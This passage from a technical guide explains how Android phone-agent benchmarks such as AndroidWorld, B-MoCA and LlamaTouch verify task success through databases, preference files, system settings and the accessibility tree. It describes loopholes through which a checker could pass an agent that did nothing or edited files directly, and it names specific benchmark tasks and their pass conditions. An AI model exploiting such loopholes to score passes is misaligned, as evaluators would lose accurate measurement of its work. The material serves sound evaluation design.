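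A query can also fail because another program has locked the database. SQLite's documentation gives Chrome and Firefox as examples of apps that lock their databases while running. The resulting error, `SQLITE_BUSY`, doesn't show whether the row exists, so the checker should wait and try again. If the error persists, the checker should report the result as undetermined, because reporting a failure would count against the agent.

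### Checking saved files

Photos, recordings, notes and downloads are often separate files, which a checker can inspect without knowing any database schema. Rawles and colleagues use the same code to look for a file in file managers, note-taking apps and media players. The simplest check confirms that a file exists at a given path, but even this can require more than one test. If the task is to move a file, the file should be in the new folder and absent from the old one; otherwise, an agent that only copied it would pass. A copied file should be in both folders.

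Some tasks require the agent to produce both a database record and a file. One AndroidWorld template asks the agent to create a playlist in the Retro Music app and export it to the Downloads folder. The published task list gives only "database query" as the validation method, but a query can confirm only that the playlist exists in the app. Confirming the export requires checking the folder for the file.

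A checker that expects one exact file name wrongly fails a task when the app produces another valid name. Apps often add an extension such as `.md` automatically, and two of AndroidWorld's known errors are of this kind. In *VeriCUA* (2026), a language model writes checks for Android tasks. It is told to prefer listing a directory and examining the result over testing for one expected path, because the agent may have used a different valid name or location.

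The check should be only as strict as the instruction. "Record an audio clip and save it" allows any file name, so the checker can compare the folder before and after the task and accept a new recording. If the instruction for a drawing is "Save it in the Pictures folder", a drawing saved in Downloads should fail. Without a list of the files that existed before the task, a broad search could find an old recording and pass an agent that did nothing.

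#### Comparing text

An exact comparison works well for a note whose complete text is in the instruction. AndroidWorld's published check for editing a note in Markor compares the file with the full text expected after the edit:

`file_exists(file_name, content=expected_content)`

A weaker check might only look for the new text somewhere in the file. Rawles and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to add a line before a note's existing content but put it after. The weaker check would have passed that attempt because the line was in the file. It would also pass an agent that added the new text but didn't remove the old text it was supposed to replace.

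Exact comparisons can be too strict when the instruction is imprecise. AndroidWorld's task for merging three notes says to "add a new line" between them, which could mean starting each note on the next line or leaving a blank line. Midscene changed its copy of the check to accept both. It also relaxed the check on recipe quantities, which are stored in a database. The agent may leave out the unit, but a wrong amount or an incompatible unit still fails.

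Both changes accept particular alternatives and keep the rest of the comparison exact, which is safer than accepting any text that is "close enough". A one-character difference is harmless if it is a line break at the end of a note, but not if it changes a $15 expense to $75. It makes sense to list the differences that a user would ignore and remove only those before comparing. Midscene's reported first-attempt success rate of 93.1% includes the effect of its looser checks, so it isn't directly comparable with a score under the official ones.

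#### Photos, recordings and drawings

The existence of a media file is weak evidence of its content. AndroidWorld's drawing task requires the agent to save a new drawing under a given name in the Pictures folder, and the published check is that the file exists. A blank canvas would pass. That is fair because the instruction does not specify what to draw, but a pass shows only that the agent can create and save a file. The same check would be inadequate for "draw a red circle".

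A checker can, without judging the image or sound, confirm that a new file is not empty, that a standard program can open it, and that a recording lasts as long as the user requested. For "take one photo", it can require exactly one new image. These checks don't show whether the photo is of the requested subject, such as a receipt on the table. A person, or a model that accepts images, would have to look at it.

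When the benchmark supplied the original file, the checker can compare the saved file with it. In a task to copy a receipt image from one folder to another, the checker can calculate a hash, a short value derived from every byte in a file, for the original and the copy. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. *LegacyWorld* uses hashes and directory listings in its general checks for wanted and unwanted changes. A hash is unsuitable if the app compresses or resizes the image when saving it, because the bytes change even if the picture looks the same.

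### What storage cannot confirm

When an app's main record is on a server, the copy on the phone may be wrong as well as incomplete. For example, a shopping app may store an order that the shop later rejects. *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps, does not inspect app data because commercial apps do not give benchmark builders access to their internal state. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 18 replacement apps built for activities such as shopping, banking and booking travel, with the data and the server under the benchmark's control. These apps support 180 of the benchmark's 300 tasks across phones, computers and the web. Checks can then cover the server's records, but the benchmark tests agents on apps that nobody uses outside it.

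Database checks also miss unsaved edits. One AndroidWorld task tells the agent to fill in a new contact's name and phone number but not to press "Save". The contacts database can show that no new contact was saved, but not whether the agent filled in the fields, so AndroidWorld checks the fields on the screen.

An app may also hold a change in memory and write it to storage a little later. Android carries out actions asynchronously, so a checker that runs as soon as the agent stops may be too early. Repeating the query for a few seconds before reporting a failure adds little time, but it doesn't help if the app never stores the value.

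Encryption can make a database unreadable even with root access. Any SQLite program can open an ordinary database file, but Appsecco's *Storage Analysis Using SQLite Browser* notes that some apps use an encrypted variant. The checker would then need the key. The error "file is encrypted or is not a database" does not prove that the app uses encryption, because SQLite versions from before July 2010 give much the same message when opening an ordinary database with a write-ahead log. Checking the tool's SQLite version first can rule out this cause.

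Finally, a correct database row may not appear on the screen. A calendar event can belong to a calendar that the user has hidden, and an app that is already running may keep showing an old list after another program changes its database. A checker that reads only the database would pass both cases, even though the user would not see the new event in the app.

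## Checking preference files and system settings

Many tasks change how an app behaves without adding an item to it. The agent might have to turn on a dark theme, or make reminders appear half an hour before each event. An app can keep these settings in its database or in SharedPreferences, a simpler Android store that keeps named values in a small XML file. Android manages settings that affect the whole phone, such as Wi-Fi, and a checker reads those through adb commands.

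### Reading a preference file

An app's preference files are normally in `/data/data/<package name>/shared_prefs/`, inside its private directory, so the checker needs root access. Suppose a calendar app has a switch for its dark theme and a default reminder time. After a user turns on the theme and chooses 30 minutes, the file might contain:

```
<?xml version='1.0' encoding='utf-8' standalone='yes' ?>
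<map>
    <boolean name="dark_theme" value="true" />
    <int name="default_reminder_minutes" value="30" />
</map>
```

Each entry has a type, a name (called the key) and a value. Android Developers' *Editor* lists six types: true/false values, two sizes of whole number, decimal numbers, text, and sets of text items. The checker should use an XML parser to find the entry with the right key and type, then compare its value. In Python, the test for the theme could be:

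```
entry   = root.find("boolean[@name='dark_theme']")
success = entry is not None and entry.get("value") == "true"
```

Searching the whole file for the word "true" would produce a false pass if any other switch were on. Type conversion can also cause errors. Python treats all non-empty text as true, so `bool("false")` returns `True`. A checker that used it would pass an agent that left the theme off. Comparing the text "30" with the number 30 would fail a correct attempt.

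To find the right key, the author can change the setting by hand and compare the files before and after, as with a database. Android Developers recommends keeping an app's settings in its default preference file, so the default file is a good place to start. The Wikipedia app's file, for example, is `org.wikipedia_preferences.xml`.

### When the key is missing

A new installation may have no `dark_theme` entry. The app's code can supply a default value when the key is absent, and the checker cannot find that default in the preference file.

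If the task is to turn off the dark theme, one app might save `false`, while another might delete the key and rely on its default. A checker that required `false` would wrongly fail the agent in the second app. Treating every missing key as `false` is also unsafe, because the default could be "on" or "follow the phone's theme".

The author can find the default by clearing the app's data, opening the app and looking at its settings screen. Changing the option and changing it back then shows whether the app saves the default explicitly. The checker can then include a rule such as "a missing `dark_theme` means off" for the app version the benchmark installs.

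A task can also be complete before the agent begins if its target value is the default. For example, if reminders default to 30 minutes, a task to set them to 30 minutes is already done, even though the file has no reminder entry. The set-up code should set a different value first.

### Changes that have not reached the file

A running app uses a copy of its preferences in memory. The `commit()` method writes a change to disk before the app continues and returns `true` if the write succeeded. The `apply()` method updates the copy in memory immediately but writes to disk in the background, and it doesn't notify the app if the write fails.

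With `apply()`, a checker can read the file too early:

1. The agent turns on the dark theme. The value in memory becomes `true` and the screen turns dark, but the file still contains `false`.
2. The agent reports that it has finished. The checker reads the file and returns a false fail.
3. The background write finishes, and the file now contains `true`.

If an `apply()` write has not yet reached the preference file, repeating the check for a few seconds usually solves the problem. The checker can also press the Home button before reading the file. According to Android Developers, Android makes sure that pending `apply()` writes finish when an app's screens or background services start or stop. Pressing Home changes the display, so a check that also uses the accessibility tree should read it first. Force-stopping the app is a worse choice because it can end the process before the write finishes.

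If something other than the app edits the preference file, a running app normally keeps using its copy in memory, and it may overwrite the file the next time it saves a preference. Set-up code should therefore stop the app before changing the file. As with a database, a checker could also pass an agent that edited the file while the app was running, even if the screen stayed light.

### DataStore and encrypted preferences

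Newer apps may use DataStore, Google's replacement for SharedPreferences. Its simpler version stores named values in a binary Protocol Buffers file, typically under `files/datastore/` with the extension `.preferences_pb`. An XML parser cannot read this file, so the checker needs a Protocol Buffers decoder. Another version lets developers define their own data structure, and the checker then needs that definition to interpret each field.

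Some apps encrypt their SharedPreferences, so the file is still XML but the preference names and values are unreadable. A checker with root access can read the file but may not be able to decrypt it, because Android's Keystore is designed to stop encryption keys from leaving the device's protected storage. A benchmark that controls the app can add a test function that reports the decrypted value. For other apps, checking the settings screen is usually more practical.

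In both cases, a checker that looks only in `shared_prefs` may find no file or no matching key. It should not treat this as evidence that the setting has its default value unless the author has confirmed that the app stores the setting there.

### What benchmarks check in saved preferences

*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) checks preference files in about 20 of its 131 tasks. The tasks checked this way all involve the photo editor Snapseed or the Wikipedia app. For Snapseed, the files show whether the agent chose the dark theme, 100% JPG quality or an image size of 2,000 pixels. The benchmark also uses system logs and on-screen elements.

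Writing a checker requires knowing how the app stores its settings. The Wikipedia app, for example, saves the on/off choices for topics in the user's feed as one list, such as `[false,false,true,...]`, in which each position stands for a topic. If an update changed the order of the topics, the same list would have a different meaning. Some of the Wikipedia tasks also require the agent to return to the feed. The preference file doesn't record this, so the checker also tests whether the feed's tab is selected on the screen.

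The app saves text size as the number of steps above or below normal. A size of 50% is stored as -5, and one task for 180% expects 8, which suggests that each step is ten percentage points. But the published list gives -5 for another task that asks for 180%. This may only be a misprint, but if the code contains the same value, the checker fails every agent that sets 180% and passes one that sets 50%. Completing the task once by hand and running the checker would reveal the error.

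OS-Omni, which Shen and colleagues designed to score saved state rather than visual progress, checks preferences in the music app Spotube. In one task, the agent must repair a profile by choosing English as the language, Austria as the region, a light theme and several other options. The checker looks for the codes `en` and `AT`, which the agent never has to type. The agent must also make Jiosaavn Audio the only default audio source, so checking that it is among the selected sources would not be enough.

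In another Spotube task, the agent must queue eight songs in a given order, with the first one playing on repeat. The checker compares the saved queue with the requested one and checks that the repeat mode is `single`. This confirms that the app saved the queue and the mode, but not that any music played. In a third task, the agent must start a song by A. R. Rahman. The checker also requires the latest media update to be no more than 20 seconds old, which helps to exclude playback from before the attempt. A pass doesn't require audible sound, because the task description specifies a "play attempt".

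A saved preference is good evidence that the app recorded a choice. It is weaker evidence that the choice took effect, since an app may need to restart before it changes its theme or language. If the user would expect to see the change immediately, the checker should also inspect the screen.

A preference entry also does not normally show what wrote it. Apps save values on their own when they first open, when they update and when they copy settings from an online account. As with a database, comparing the files before and after leaving the app idle reveals these changes. If the target value appears without any action by the agent, the task needs a different starting state or check.

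### Android's own settings

Android groups its settings into three collections, which *Settings Mutation*, a guide to an automation tool, describes with examples. The `global` collection covers the whole device, including airplane mode. The `system` collection has user preferences such as brightness and volume, and `secure` has sensitive settings such as location and accessibility. Dendron's *settings*, a command reference, gives the commands for reading them:

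```
adb shell settings get global airplane_mode_on
adb shell settings get system screen_brightness
```

These commands generally work without root access, so they are also useful on ordinary phones. If a setting has no stored value, the command prints `null`. As with an app's preferences, Android may then be using a default, so the checker should not convert `null` to 0.

The Android services that manage Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, the display and running apps can also report their current state, which the `dumpsys` command prints as text.

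| What the checker needs to know | Stored setting | Report on current condition |
|---|---|---|
| Is Wi-Fi on? | `settings get global wifi_on` | `dumpsys wifi` |
| Is Bluetooth on? | `settings get global bluetooth_on` | `dumpsys bluetooth_manager` |
| How bright is the screen? | `settings get system screen_brightness` | `dumpsys display` |
| Which app is in the foreground? | None | `dumpsys activity activities` |

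A stored setting is easier to read than a system report because the command that reads it returns a single value. System reports are long and their wording can differ between Android versions, so a checker that searches them for a phrase needs testing on the version the benchmark uses.

A setting may have more than two possible values. In Android's code, a `wifi_on` value of 1 means Wi-Fi is on, and 2 means the user has turned it on while airplane mode is active. A checker that accepted only 1 would wrongly fail an agent that turned on Wi-Fi in airplane mode.

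#### Log messages record events

Lee and colleagues check several phone settings by searching the system log. For "turn on wifi", the checker looks for a message that the Settings app requested the change. Unlike the stored value, this message can show how the agent did the task. But the check may be too strict, because an agent could turn on Wi-Fi from the panel at the top of the screen, which belongs to a different part of Android.

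Their published pattern for "decrease screen brightness" has the opposite problem. It matches a message about a manual brightness change in either direction, so it could also match when an agent makes the screen brighter. Comparing the brightness before and after the attempt would avoid this error.

Logs and activity reports can also give different results for whether an app is open. A log message that an app started remains true after the agent leaves the app, while the activity report shows which app is in front when the checker runs. The log might be enough for the task "open the camera", but the checker needs the activity report if the user wants the camera ready to use at the end.

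### A setting and the phone's actual condition

A setting records what the user or an app requested, which may differ from the hardware's actual state. For example, Wi-Fi can be on without being connected to a network. This satisfies the instruction "turn Wi-Fi on", but "connect to the office network" requires checking the current connection. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth also take a moment to turn on, so the stored value may change before they are ready.

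Screen brightness can differ from its stored value. According to Expo, a toolkit for building apps, Android has one brightness setting for the whole phone and another for each app, so a video app can brighten the screen while the phone-wide value stays the same. Android also has an automatic mode, adaptive brightness, which learns from a person's slider adjustments which level they prefer in different light (Android Developers Blog, 2018).

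If the task is to set the brightness to a particular level, the benchmark should turn off automatic brightness during set-up. Samsung Knox's guide for administrators, *Set screen brightness* (2023), also distinguishes between adaptive brightness and a fixed value from 0 to 255, and recommends a fixed value for devices in enclosures that interfere with adaptive brightness. An emulator has no physical backlight, so a check on AndroidWorld can confirm only the brightness that Android requested.

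### Maximum brightness: 255 or 100%?

AndroidWorld's check for maximum brightness accepts only a stored value of 255, but Zhang found that Settings displays 100% from 249 upwards. An agent that drags the slider almost to the end can therefore stop at 251, see 100% and fail the check.

Simple division doesn't explain this range, because 249 is only 97.6% of 255. The slider in Android's source code follows a curve that gives more space to dim levels, where small differences are easier to see. For the upper half of the slider, its position is:

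`position = 0.1788 × ln(12b − 0.2847) + 0.5599`

Here `b` is the stored value divided by 255, and a position of 1 is the end of the slider. A stored value of 249 gives a position of 0.9956, which rounds to 100%, while 248 gives 0.9949, which rounds to 99%.

The curve would cause a larger error in a task such as "set the brightness to 50%". By the same calculation, the middle of the slider corresponds to a stored value of about 21, while a stored value of 128 appears as 87%. A checker that tested for 128, half of 255, would fail an agent that set the slider correctly.

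Zhang corrected the maximum-brightness check to accept the whole range. This and corrections to three other task templates changed between 0 and 12 of each agent's 348 results. Twelve results equal 3.4 percentage points, about the same as the gap between the two best agents in the study.

The stored value is more precise than the user's request. Someone who asks for maximum brightness wants the slider at 100% and can't see whether the stored value is 251 or 255. The check should accept every value that Settings displays as 100%, and no others. Accepting anything above 240, for instance, would pass an agent that stopped at 99%. The task author can find the correct range by setting each value through adb and noting the percentage displayed. For an option with fixed steps, such as Wikipedia's text size, each step has its own stored value, so the checker should require an exact match.

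## Checking the screen through the accessibility tree

Some results appear on the screen but never reach storage, such as the digits of a timer that nobody has started. A program can check them by reading the accessibility tree, which Android provides so that screen readers can describe an app to blind users. Papers on phone agents also call it the view hierarchy, the UI tree or the XML.

Benchmark builders disagree about how much to rely on checking the screen. Rawles and colleagues use it as a fallback because an app's stored state changes less than its appearance. *AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu et al., 2024) argues that device state represents only some kinds of task, while matching screens lets a benchmark cover nearly all of them.

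### How Android builds the tree

An app's screen consists of views, which include buttons, text fields, images and the invisible containers that arrange them. When an accessibility service such as a screen reader requests the content of a window, Android returns a tree of nodes. Most nodes correspond to one view and are nested much like the views, so the node for a list contains a node for each visible row.

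Android Developers' *AccessibilityNodeInfo* notes that a custom view can supply a whole tree of nodes, so views and nodes do not always match one to one. For example, a calendar app might draw an entire month as one view. Its developer can add a node for each day, but otherwise the tree may contain a single node for the month and none of its dates.

These are the attributes that checkers use most, with examples from an imaginary alarm app:

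| Attribute | Example | What it gives the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `10:30 AM` | The words or digits on display |
| Content description | `Delete alarm` | A label for a control that shows only an icon |
| Resource identifier | `com.example.clock:id/alarm_switch` | The developer's name for the element |
| Class | `android.widget.Switch` | The kind of element |
| Bounds | `[880,410][1010,490]` | Two corners of its rectangle, in pixels |
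| Checked | `true` | Whether a switch or box is on |
| Enabled | `true` | Whether a user can operate it |

A resource identifier is a good way to find an element because it doesn't change with the phone's language. But the rows of a list normally share the same identifiers. If the task is to turn on the 10:30 alarm and the app also shows one for 7:00, a checker that looks for any switch with `checked="true"` would pass an agent that turned on the wrong alarm. The checker has to find the text "10:30 AM", move up to the node for that row and then read the switch inside it.

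Android's class reference lists separate flags for whether a node can be checked and whether it is checked. A plain label has `checked="false"` because it cannot be checked, so a checker that expects a switch to be off should confirm that the node it found is a switch.

### Two ways to read the tree

The command `adb shell uiautomator dump` saves the tree as an XML file. It needs neither root access nor an extra app, but it is slow. *Mobile-Env* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 2.53 seconds per dump, compared with about 0.02 seconds for a screenshot. Reading the tree after each of 12 actions would add about half a minute to an attempt, and a brief confirmation message could disappear before the dump finished.

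The command also waits for the screen to stop changing. According to Xu and colleagues, it fails if a playback bar or an animation keeps the page changing past a time limit. *MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same failure with videos. As with a locked database, the checker should try again and, if that fails, report the result as undetermined.

The alternative is to install an accessibility service on the phone that forwards the tree to the benchmark's computer. AndroidWorld uses a forwarding app from AndroidEnv. Xu and colleagues wrote their own service for recording human demonstrations, so that the demonstrator could choose when to capture a page with moving content. A service can also receive the events Android sends when, for example, a user clicks a button or a new window opens.

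AndroidWorld's tree covers all current windows, which can include the status bar and the keyboard as well as the app. If the agent has to enter the name "Laundry", the same word might also appear in a notification or as a keyboard suggestion, so the checker should search only the nodes with the app's package name.

### Checking the timer step by step

AndroidWorld's published check for the timer task is `timer_displays(time, ui_hierarchy)`. Suppose the request is again for 16 minutes and 35 seconds, and an imaginary clock app produces this tree, shown here without most of its attributes:

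```
<node class="android.widget.FrameLayout" package="com.example.clock">
    <node text="Timer" selected="true" />
    <node resource-id="com.example.clock:id/time" text="00h 16m 35s" />
    <node resource-id="com.example.clock:id/start_pause"
          content-desc="Start" enabled="true" />
</node>
```

The checker first finds the node for the time, which is safer to do by resource identifier than by screen position. Android Authority's *Google Clock's new timer UI is here* (2026) describes a redesign that moves the start button, adds presets for 1, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and arranges multiple timers in a grid. On that screen, searching the whole tree for "10:00" might match a preset or a timer left over from an earlier attempt. AndroidWorld avoids this change by using fixed versions of Android and its built-in apps.

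The checker then has to convert the text to a form it can compare. In H Company's recording of this task, the empty entry screen shows "00h 00m 00s", while the agent later refers to the paused timer as 16:35. Converting that time to seconds from either format gives 16 × 60 + 35 = 995. Deleting everything except the digits would be simpler but unsafe, because "16h 35m" and "16:35" would both become 1635.

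The display can still read 16:35 for a moment after the timer starts, so the checker also has to confirm that the timer is not running. In this app, the button's description is "Start" when the timer is stopped and "Pause" when it is running:

```
display = find(id="com.example.clock:id/time")
button  = find(id="com.example.clock:id/start_pause")
success = to_seconds(display.text) == 995 and button.description == "Start"
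```

| What the agent did | Time shown | Button | Check of the time | Check of the time and button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the digits and stopped | 00h 16m 35s | Start | Pass | Pass |
| Started the timer a moment ago | 16:35 | Pause | False pass | Fail |
| Started the timer four seconds ago | 16:31 | Pause | Fail | Fail |
| Entered 16 hours and 35 minutes | 16h 35m 00s | Start | Fail | Fail |
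| Started the timer, then paused and reset it | 16:35 | Start | Pass | Pass |

If the button has no usable label, the checker can read the time twice, two seconds apart, and require 995 in both readings. Neither method can distinguish the first row of the table from the last, because both check the screen only at the end.

### Waiting for the screen to settle

If the checker reads the tree while one page is replacing another, it may find nodes from either page or from both. AndroidWorld's function for reading the screen has an optional setting, `wait_to_stabilize`, which uses rules of thumb to avoid reading mid-change. A simple version would read the tree every half second until two consecutive trees match. AndroidLab waits a fixed three seconds after each action, which is easier to program but wastes time on fast pages and may be too short for slow ones.

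A running timer changes every second, so two consecutive trees might never match. The wait for a match therefore needs a time limit, after which the checker should judge the latest tree. If the checker instead discarded the attempt as a technical error, it would miss the mistake that the timer check is meant to catch. With `uiautomator dump`, a running countdown might prevent the checker from getting a tree, so a forwarding service is the better choice for this task.

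A screen can stop changing before it has finished loading. A page waiting for data may show the same "Loading" message for several seconds, so a checker that finds no match should try again before reporting a failure.

The checker should also request new nodes each time it checks the screen. According to Android Developers, a node becomes immutable once Android has delivered it to a service. If the checker saved a switch's node before the agent turned the switch on, that node will still contain `checked="false"` afterwards.

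### Text that varies between phones

An exact text comparison can fail because of the phone's settings. Lee and colleagues designed B-MoCA to test agents on phones that differ in language, text size, wallpaper, icon position and model. They created 45 configurations, 35 for training and 10 for testing. The alarm screen has a round clock face in one configuration and a rectangular one in another.

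Some of B-MoCA's checkers test a flag on the screen, such as whether a box is checked. Others use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe a set of acceptable texts. For an alarm at 10:30 in the morning, a pattern might be:

`^10:30\s?(AM|am)$`

This pattern accepts "10:30 AM" and "10:30am" but not "10:30 PM". The `\s?` matches an optional space, including the narrow space that some Android versions put before "AM". That space looks normal but would make an exact comparison fail.

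A phone with a 24-hour clock would show the alarm as "10:30", and the pattern would produce a false fail. Making "AM" optional would fix that but could cause a false pass on a 12-hour phone if the app puts "PM" in a separate node. It is safest for the checker to read the phone's clock format before choosing the pattern. A flag avoids the problem because `checked="true"` is the same in every language.

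### Text the agent typed but did not save

A form can look the same just before and just after the user saves it. Wang and colleagues encountered this with note-taking, where an app may briefly confirm the save and then stay on the editing page. In such cases, MobileAgentBench, which has 100 tasks in ten open-source apps, checks accessibility events as well as the tree. For a task to create a calendar entry called "Laundry", the checker confirms that the name field contains "Laundry" and listens for a click on the "Save" button.

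Wang and colleagues use events because matching a tap's coordinates to a button's bounds can give the wrong answer. Developers often make the touchable area larger than the visible button, so a tap just outside the bounds may still press the button. Only Android's own code can determine for certain which element responded, and the event identifies that element.

A click on "Save" doesn't prove that the app saved anything, because the app may have rejected the form over a missing field. Some apps also save when the user presses Back, so a checker that requires the click would wrongly fail those runs. A database query would settle both cases if the checker had access to the database.

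Android may put an empty field's grey hint, such as "Title", in the text attribute. A check that the title is not blank would then pass a form the agent never touched.

### Tasks that need more than one screen

The last screen may not contain all the evidence that a task succeeded. For example, an alarm's editing page might show its label and vibration setting, while the list of alarms shows only the time. AndroidLab therefore divides each of its 93 operation tasks into sub-goals and identifies the page elements that show each one is complete. It records each sub-goal as the agent completes it, and the task succeeds only if all are complete. For a few tasks, the checker reads the device's state directly.

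Of AndroidLab's 138 tasks in nine apps, the other 45 are questions about data on the phone. A language model compares the agent's answer with one that the researchers prepared. This avoids rejecting a correct answer because of its wording, but the verdict depends on the model's judgement.

Mobile-Env offers more ways to combine evidence. It has 74 tasks in live apps and another 150, generated from 13 templates, in a fixed copy of the WikiHow app. Its checkers can use the tree, text or icons recognised in the screenshot, system logs and the agent's replies. A task author connects these signals in three ways:

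- All of them must be present. An email is ready to send only if both the recipient and the message are correct.
- Any one of them is enough. Airplane mode can appear as on in the quick settings panel or in the Settings app.
- They must occur in order. The agent has to put an item in the shopping cart before it places the order.

The tree can also supply the expected answer. In one Mobile-Env task, the agent must report a login code from an authenticator app. The code changes with time, so the task writer can't specify it in advance. The checker reads the current code from the screen and compares it with the agent's reply.

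*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, treats Mobile-Env as a step from recorded demonstrations towards controlled tests on a working phone, and places AndroidWorld and MobileAgentBench later in the same development.

### LlamaTouch and its measured accuracy

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) checks task success from a recording of the attempt. The benchmark has 496 tasks in 57 apps. A person completed each task once and marked its "essential states", the screen elements that any successful attempt should produce. If the task is to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, the essential states are the text "Your cart is empty" and an element that identifies the cart page.

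After an attempt, the checker goes through the recorded screens in order. It first looks for the right page by comparing the activity, Android's name for an app screen. If several pages share one activity, it converts the text and structure of each screen to a list of numbers and accepts a screen whose similarity to the right page is at least 0.85. It then looks for the marked elements on the page. Most must match exactly, including attributes such as text and class, but a search box can contain similar words, such as "Excel" for "Microsoft Excel".

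The LlamaTouch study compared the checker with human judges, who reviewed recordings of every attempt by four agents. On average, the checker agreed with the judges 94.93% of the time. But the agents failed most tasks, so a program that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed with the judges 93.86% of the time.

The published percentages imply these totals for the four agents:

| LlamaTouch's verdict | Judges: task done | Judges: task not done |
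|---|---|---|
| Pass | 96 | 75 |
| Fail | 25 | 1,778 |

The checker recognised 96 of the 121 successes (79%), but 75 of its 171 passes (44%) were false. As a result, it gave the agents an average success rate of 8.67%, compared with 6.14% from the judges.

Those agents date from 2023 and 2024, and the same checker would make a different mix of errors with a stronger agent. If an agent completed 80% of the tasks and the checker made each kind of error at the same rate as before, only about 1% of the checker's passes would be false. But it would miss so many successes that the agent would score about 64%.

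To test which comparisons mattered, Zhang and colleagues limited LlamaTouch's exact matching to the activity name. The checker then passed 23.21% of attempts, nearly four times the share the judges passed. Evidently, many agents reached the right page without completing the task.

A check based on a human demonstration can also be too strict. If the task is to delete YouTube, the annotator might mark the click on "Uninstall" as essential. An agent that finds YouTube already missing has nothing to click, so it would fail even though the phone is in the requested state. Setting up the phone with YouTube installed would prevent this.

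### What the tree leaves out

Long lists are the most common source of error. To save memory, Android apps usually create views only for the rows on display and perhaps a few nearby, so the tree may contain only 8 of a list's 40 rows. If the task is to delete a note called "Old plans", the note may be missing from the tree only because it is further down the list. According to Android Developers, the node for a list can carry collection information, which may include the total number of rows. That total could show that 39 notes remain, but not which one the agent deleted. To identify the deleted note, the checker would have to scroll through the list and combine the trees.

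Drawings, maps and videos normally appear in the tree as one node each, with nothing about the strokes, pins or frames inside. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must make a drawing in Chrome with three given colours and press "Submit", and the task list gives on-screen elements as the validation method. The tree doesn't include the drawing's colours, but the check can still work because the benchmark provides the web page, and the page's code can examine the drawing and display a result as text.

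An icon without a content description is similarly uninformative. If an app marks a favourite by filling in a star, and the developer added no label or flag, the node is identical whether the star is full or empty. A custom control's `checked` flag can even be wrong, if the developer forgot to update it when the picture changes. The author can detect this by operating the control by hand and comparing the trees before and after.

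Web content inside apps can also be hard to check through the tree. LlamaTouch cannot evaluate some apps built with WebView, the Android component that displays web pages, because it cannot get their tree. Rawles and colleagues suspect that incomplete trees also affected agents on 92 small web tasks they adapted for Android. An agent using GPT-4 Turbo completed 59.7% of the web tasks it attempted with the tree alone and 67.7% when it also had screenshots. On AndroidWorld's ordinary apps, it did better with the tree alone (30.6%) than with screenshots added (25.4%). The checker for the web tasks doesn't need the tree, because the pages' own JavaScript determines success.

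A screenshot shows drawings, map pins and filled stars. It also shows when a pop-up covers a label or the label is too long to fit, while the accessibility tree may hold the full text in either case. But a program that works from pixels has to recognise the text and interpret the controls. Rawles and colleagues describe an agent that failed to notice that the "All-day" box for a calendar event was unchecked, which the tree records as a true-or-false flag.

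Misreading the screen can cause an agent to fail. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) compared agents that received an exact text description of each screen with agents that relied on a small vision model's transcription of half-size screenshots. The agents succeeded far less often with the transcriptions. The experiment didn't test checkers, but a screenshot judge also depends on reading the screen correctly.

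### During the attempt or after it

AndroidWorld checks the timer once, after the agent has stopped. An agent that sets the timer correctly and then returns to the home screen fails, because the digits are no longer in the tree. Checking throughout the attempt solves this problem. Agents often continue after completing a task. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests, AppAgent completed 40 of the 100 tasks but failed to stop promptly in about 16 of them.

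Checking during the attempt creates the opposite risk, since a correct state may not last. B-MoCA ends an attempt as soon as its checker detects success, so the agent has no chance to undo its work. LlamaTouch reviews the whole recording, but a screen that matched earlier still counts if the agent later reversed the change. For the shopping cart task, the two approaches can give these results:

| What the agent did | Check of the last screen | Check of all screens |
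|---|---|---|
| Emptied the cart and stopped | Pass | Pass |
| Emptied the cart and returned to the home screen | False fail | Pass |
| Emptied the cart, then put an item back | Fail | False pass |

Typing can produce a correct state by accident. Clock apps often fill in a timer from the right, so an agent that taps 1, 6, 3 and 5 sets the timer to 1 second, then 16 seconds, then 1 minute and 63 seconds, and finally 16 minutes and 35 seconds. If the task were to set a 16-second timer, a checker that read the screen after every tap would pass this agent after the second tap, even though it ends on the wrong time.

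One remedy is to collect evidence during the attempt but judge success only at the end. For each relevant page, the checker keeps only the most recent tree. If the agent empties the cart, puts an item back and looks at the cart again, the latest cart tree shows the item and the attempt fails. But if the agent adds the item from a product page and never reopens the cart, the latest cart tree still shows an empty cart, and the attempt wrongly passes.

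To catch that case, the checker can open the cart itself once the agent has stopped. Doing this during the attempt would interfere with the agent's next action, so MobileAgentBench never leaves the current page. Changing pages after the attempt also carries some risk. Zhang and colleagues designed Mobile-Env to observe passively because a check that saves a file or closes an app can change the result. For example, leaving an editing page might save a draft the agent had left unsaved, so the checker should store the final tree before doing anything else.

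## Choosing and combining sources, including when app data cannot be read

A single result often leaves evidence in several places. When an agent sets an alarm, the clock app may save a row in its database, add a switch to the accessibility tree and draw the new time on the screen. The checker's author has to decide which of these to read, based mostly on what the instruction asks for.

### Matching the source to the goal

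Four questions settle the choice for most tasks:

1. Should the result still be there after the app closes? If so, read stored state: the database or folder for a record or file, and the preference file or system setting for an option.
2. Does the user want the phone left showing something, such as a timer that nobody has started? If so, read the accessibility tree before doing anything that could change the screen.
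3. Does the user want information? If so, compare the agent's reply with an answer that the benchmark has worked out from its own data.
4. Can somebody judge the result only by looking at it? If so, a person or a multimodal model has to examine the image.

When the answer to more than one question is yes, each part of the instruction needs its own source. For example, to check "Draw a red circle and save it in the Pictures folder", the checker needs to confirm that the file is in the folder and inspect the image for the circle. If the instruction also limits how the agent may work, as in "fill the cart but don't pay", the checker needs a record of the agent's actions or of the app's transactions.

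| Task type | Stored records and files | Preferences and settings | Accessibility tree | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, edit or delete an item | Confirm the saved values; miss whether the app displays them | Usually nothing | Confirms the rows on display; misses the rest of the list | Confirm the same rows, if the judge reads them correctly |
| Change an option | Confirm it if the app keeps options in its database | Confirm the saved choice; miss whether it took effect | Confirms a properly labelled switch | Confirm a visible effect, such as a dark theme |
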